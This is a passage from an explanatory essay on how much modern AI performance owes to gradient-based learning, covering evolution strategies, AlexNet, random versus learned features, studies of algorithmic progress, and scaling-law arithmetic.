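Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model but used the same settings for every run of evolution strategies, so careless tuning of reinforcement learning doesn't explain the difference. But reinforcement learning is easier to match than next-word training, because policy gradients are themselves noisy and backpropagation can't remove that noise.

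In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) compared their method, EGGROLL, with GRPO, which uses backpropagation, on the same hardware and for the same running time. EGGROLL builds each random change to a table of weights from one random column and one random row, which lets a GPU test many changes at once. On Countdown, a pretrained recurrent model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. The recurrent design favoured EGGROLL because it left more memory for testing changes in parallel. With Qwen transformers, the two methods performed about equally well.

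Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch. It stored its weights as 8-bit integers, which rules out ordinary gradients, and its loss was 3.40 bits per byte of text. A transformer with the same depth and width, trained with backpropagation on batches of the same size, reached 3.58, but it used plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, which probably held it back. Both losses are high compared with those of large language models, which get below 1 bit per byte. EGGROLL also needed a population of about a million and roughly 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer. A transformer of that size has only about 5 million weights, so a million random directions cover a substantial part of the space, which they couldn't do for a large model.

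## How much of modern performance is owed to gradient-based learning?

Before deep learning, engineers who built image or speech recognition systems usually designed the features by hand, and only a classifier on top learned from examples. In deep learning, a general-purpose procedure, stochastic gradient descent with gradients from backpropagation, learns the layers of features from data. These layers "are not designed by human engineers", as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) write in their *Nature* review of the field.

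"Deep learning", a 2015 review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, gives the example of telling a wolf from a Samoyed, a white dog that looks like one. Images of two Samoyeds in different poses may have very different pixels, while images of a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose may be almost identical. A classifier therefore needs features that stay the same across poses but reflect the small differences between the animals. Designing such features by hand takes a lot of skill and knowledge of the task.

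The claim is hard to test because computers, datasets and architectures all improved over the same years, and any of these could explain modern performance instead.

### AlexNet

The best-known case is the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. An answer counted as an error if the right class was not among a program's top five guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the winner, now called AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The second-best entry averaged the predictions of several classifiers that used Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of hand-designed descriptions of small image patches.

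| Entry | Error |
|---|---|
| Second-best entry | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| Five such networks, averaged | 16.4% |
| The same five and two more, trained first on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |

People usually compare the winning error rate in the 2012 ImageNet contest, 15.3%, with the runner-up's 26.2%, but two of the seven networks behind the winning result had learned from 15 million images, not just the contest's 1.2 million. The other five networks had an error rate of 16.4%, which is a fairer comparison and still far below 26.2%. The other teams had the same 1.2 million labelled photographs, so data can't explain why a network won, though it helps explain why this happened in 2012 and not in 1989.

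Most of AlexNet's design was old. It was a convolutional network with shared weights, like LeCun's digit readers, and its training used backpropagation, momentum and weight decay, all familiar by 1986. The table compares AlexNet with the first zip-code network.

| | Zip-code network, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million |
| Numbers per image | 256 | 150,528 |
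| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Free weights | 9,760 | 60 million |
| Passes through the data | 23 | about 90 |
| Training time | 3 days on a workstation | 5 to 6 days on two GPUs |

Some of the techniques Krizhevsky and colleagues used were newer. In a test on CIFAR-10, a small network with rectified units reached a given training error six times as fast as one with tanh units. They write that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks without rectified units. They also had to prevent overfitting. A label that picks one of 1,000 classes carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels carry about 12 million bits, which is not much for setting 60 million weights. They therefore trained on randomly cropped and mirrored images and used dropout, which switches off each hidden unit in certain layers with probability one half at every training step. Other new techniques mattered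 less. Normalising neighbouring feature maps cut the top-five error by 1.2 percentage points, and overlapping the pooling regions cut it by 0.3.

The researchers involved give much of the credit to data and hardware. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation" than the 1980s could offer. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) say two keys to AlexNet's victory were the labelled images that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had collected and Krizhevsky's efficient use of GPUs. They describe the network itself as basically the kind that LeCun had been developing for years.

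This is consistent with their 2015 claim. More images and faster chips were available to everyone, but AlexNet could use them to improve every layer, while a system with fixed features can use them only to train its classifier.

### Random features against learned ones

A more direct test keeps the same architecture but leaves the lower layers with random weights and trains only the layers above them. Any drop in accuracy from the fully trained network shows how much the learned features contribute.

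Learned filters add surprisingly little on easy tasks. *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) reports 99.4% accuracy on MNIST with random filters, which is higher than LeNet-5's accuracy with learned ones. Random features do worse on the photographs of CIFAR-10. The same paper cites earlier results of 53.2% and 74.8%, and suggests that those networks may have trained more than the last layer. By comparison, the small Inception network in the random-label experiments reached 86 to 89% with all its weights trained.

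In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested this on a network much like AlexNet. They split ImageNet's classes into two random halves of 500 and trained a network on each half. The networks' first guesses were right 62.5% of the time. They then built networks whose first few layers were random and stayed fixed while the rest learned from scratch. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers, and with three or more it was close to chance, which is 0.2% for 500 classes.

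Fixed layers can work well if they were trained first. When they came from the network trained on the other 500 classes, the first two worked almost perfectly, and using seven of that network's eight layers lowered accuracy by only about 8 percentage points. The drop was 25 points when one network had learned man-made objects and the other natural ones, but accuracy was still higher than with random weights.

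Training the layers together also appears to help. Yosinski and colleagues took a trained network, froze its lower layers, and retrained the upper ones from random weights on the same task. Accuracy fell when the boundary between frozen and retrained layers was in the middle of the network, especially after the fourth or fifth layer, and recovered when all the layers could learn. Features in neighbouring layers had apparently adapted to each other in ways that the upper layers couldn't rediscover alone. Backpropagation makes this mutual adaptation possible by sending error signals through all the layers at once.

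One weakness of the near-chance results is that the network with three random layers failed to fit even its training data. Yosinski and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might work much better. Kevin Jarrett and others had earlier found random filters almost as good as learned ones in networks with two or three layers, using a smaller set of photographs. Overfitting may have made the learned features look worse in those networks.

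Not all of a network's weights need to be trained. *Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks* (2018) leaves most of the weights random, trains the rest with gradient descent, and argues that the resulting features can be nearly as powerful as those of a fully trained network. This is evidence that large networks have more adjustable weights than they need, but it doesn't count against gradient-based learning, which is still needed to find the remaining weights.

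### Dividing progress between compute, data and algorithms

Several studies of language models have tried to measure the causes separately. They usually express an improvement in method as a reduction in compute. A method is twice as efficient if it reaches the same loss with half as many operations. Multiplying the compute used by this efficiency gives the "effective compute".

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. From 2014 to 2023, by their estimate, efficiency rose 22,000-fold and the compute used grew about a million-fold, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22-billion-fold. They attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to scaling and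 5 to 40% to algorithms. The share for algorithms includes better data, because their method can't separate the two.

These estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of the yearly efficiency gain from pretraining, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold when their margins of error are included. It also reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the growth rate from one such statistical model could be up to nine times too high.

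Experiments give smaller gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various improvements, including better optimisers, normalisation and activation functions. Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer with all of these gave only a 7.9-fold gain at one level of loss. But the transformer's advantage grew with scale, rising to 29-fold at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach.

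They extrapolate to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the 2023 level on the trend among notable models, and get a total gain of 3,360-fold. (The very largest models used far more operations.) This total is the product of a 352-fold gain from the move from LSTMs to transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from a better balance between model size and data, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else. But their largest transformer had 29 million weights, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and small errors in the trend could change the total considerably.

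Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of data and models by training each of seven public model designs on each of seven public text collections, all from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ operations, better data reduced the computation needed for the same performance 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. They measured performance on ten fairly easy tests, and their models were tiny by current standards. They doubt that the 3.7-fold gain reflects the real value of the research behind it, because much of that research prevented exploding gradients, memory shortages and other failures that appear only at large scale.

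Scaling still seems to be the main driver of progress in the strongest models, according to a regression comparing developers in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering, but including the ten in the data doesn't change this conclusion.

None of these studies measures how much of the performance is owed to gradient-based learning, because all the models they compare depend on it. The LSTM at one end of the comparison and the transformer at the other both learn by backpropagation. The percentages describe only what changed between 2012 and 2025, and the use of backpropagation stayed the same throughout.

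### Why the causes multiply

Even for the things that did change, a percentage can mislead, because their gains multiply and the share credited to each depends on which is counted first. Suppose compute grows tenfold and methods become four times as efficient, so effective compute grows from 1 to 40. If the compute came first, it added 9 units and the better methods then added 30. If the methods came first, they added 3 and the compute then added 36.

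Ho and colleagues deal with this by averaging each factor's contribution over all possible orders, a technique called the Shapley value. In this example, compute gets 22.5 of the 39 added units, or 58%. That is a reasonable convention, but compute alone would have added only 9 units, or 23%.

Andrej Karpathy found the same pattern in error rates in a small 2022 experiment, in which he rebuilt the 1989 zip-code network. Without changing the network's size, he tried modern training methods (cross-entropy, AdamW, dropout, rectified units and shifted copies of the images) and a training set about seven times as large. The original digits are lost, so he used shrunken ones from MNIST.

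| Test error | 7,291 digits | 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Methods close to those of 1989 | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Modern methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

More data alone cut the error by 1.35 percentage points, and better methods alone cut it by 2.50. If these effects added up, the two together would leave an error of 0.24%. If each cut the error by the same proportion with or without the other, they would leave 1.07%. The actual error was 1.25%, much closer to the second estimate.

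Multiplying the separate gains can overstate the combined gain, because improvements can overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from their changes together, whereas multiplying the separate effects would have predicted 21.7-fold. In Patel and Han's experiment, the best data and the best model together gave about a 15-fold saving, whereas the product of the separate gains is 44-fold.

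### What a cheap gradient makes affordable

The contribution of gradient-based learning is easier to see if we ask what the same hardware could do without cheap gradients. Scaling laws make a rough calculation possible. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its number of weights $N$ and its number of training tokens $D$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

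$E$ is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. Enlarging only one of them soon stops helping, because the other term remains. If both grow in proportion, the avoidable loss falls roughly as a power of the compute $C$:

$$L - E \propto C^{-b}.$$

Gundlach and colleagues measured $b = 0.093$ and cite an earlier study that found 0.154. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the avoidable loss by 19 to 30%.

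Training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations with backpropagation, or about 6 per weight per token. Finite differences take about $2N^2D$, because every weight needs its own forward pass. This comparison assumes 20 tokens per weight and a budget of $10^{25}$ operations, which Ho and colleagues give for frontier models in 2024.

| | Backpropagation | Finite differences |
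|---|---|---|
| Total operations | $120N^2$ | $40N^3$ |
| Weights | 289 billion | 63 million |
| Tokens | 5.8 trillion | 1.3 billion |

Backpropagation could train the smaller model with about $5 \times 10^{17}$ operations, a twenty-millionth of the budget. By the scaling law, the smaller model's avoidable loss is 5 to 13 times that of the larger one, depending on the exponent. This ratio is rough because it assumes the law holds over seven orders of magnitude. Finite differences are also a weak baseline, though methods that use random directions have much the same problem when training from scratch.

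Backpropagation's advantage over finite differences grows with the compute budget. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold per year, and datasets about 2.5-fold. If the trend in compute continues until 2030, developers could use roughly 3,000 times as much as now. With backpropagation, that would be enough to train a model about 55 times as large on 55 times as much text, compared with only about 14 times for each with finite differences.

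So the 2015 claim holds up in a modified form. Gradient-based learning made it worthwhile to spend far more on hardware and data, because a larger budget could improve every weight in a larger network. It didn't produce modern performance by itself, since the networks of 1989 already used it. Methods that avoid a full backward pass have not yet matched it at the scale of leading models.

### What the gradient doesn't choose

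Gradient descent finds weights for a given architecture, loss and set of data, all of which somebody has to choose. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose the size of AlexNet's filters and the connections between its GPUs, and lowered the step size by hand whenever progress stopped. An exact gradient doesn't make up for a poor choice of architecture. In the random-label experiments, fully connected networks did much worse than convolutional ones on new images.

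The balance between model size and data is another such choice. Developers at first followed a 2020 scaling law and put most additional compute into larger models. A 2022 study found that model size and dataset size should grow at the same rate. Ho and colleagues calculate that following the newer advice cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. Gradient descent could not have found this improvement during a training run, because developers fix the model's size before the run starts.

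The training objective determines how much data a network can learn from. AlexNet depended on labels from people, but a network can learn to predict missing words from unlabelled text. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton point out that transformers trained this way have revolutionised language processing.

Some recent progress comes from outside pretraining. Patel and Han write that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, which usually relies on backpropagation but also needs suitable tasks and rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that models can also improve their answers by using more compute after training, when their weights no longer change.

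LeCun, Bengio and Hinton expected deep learning to need "very little engineering by hand". They were right about features, but much of the engineering now goes into the data. GPT-2, in 2019, was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, with duplicates removed. By 2025, the makers of public datasets were training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had more than $1 billion in revenue.
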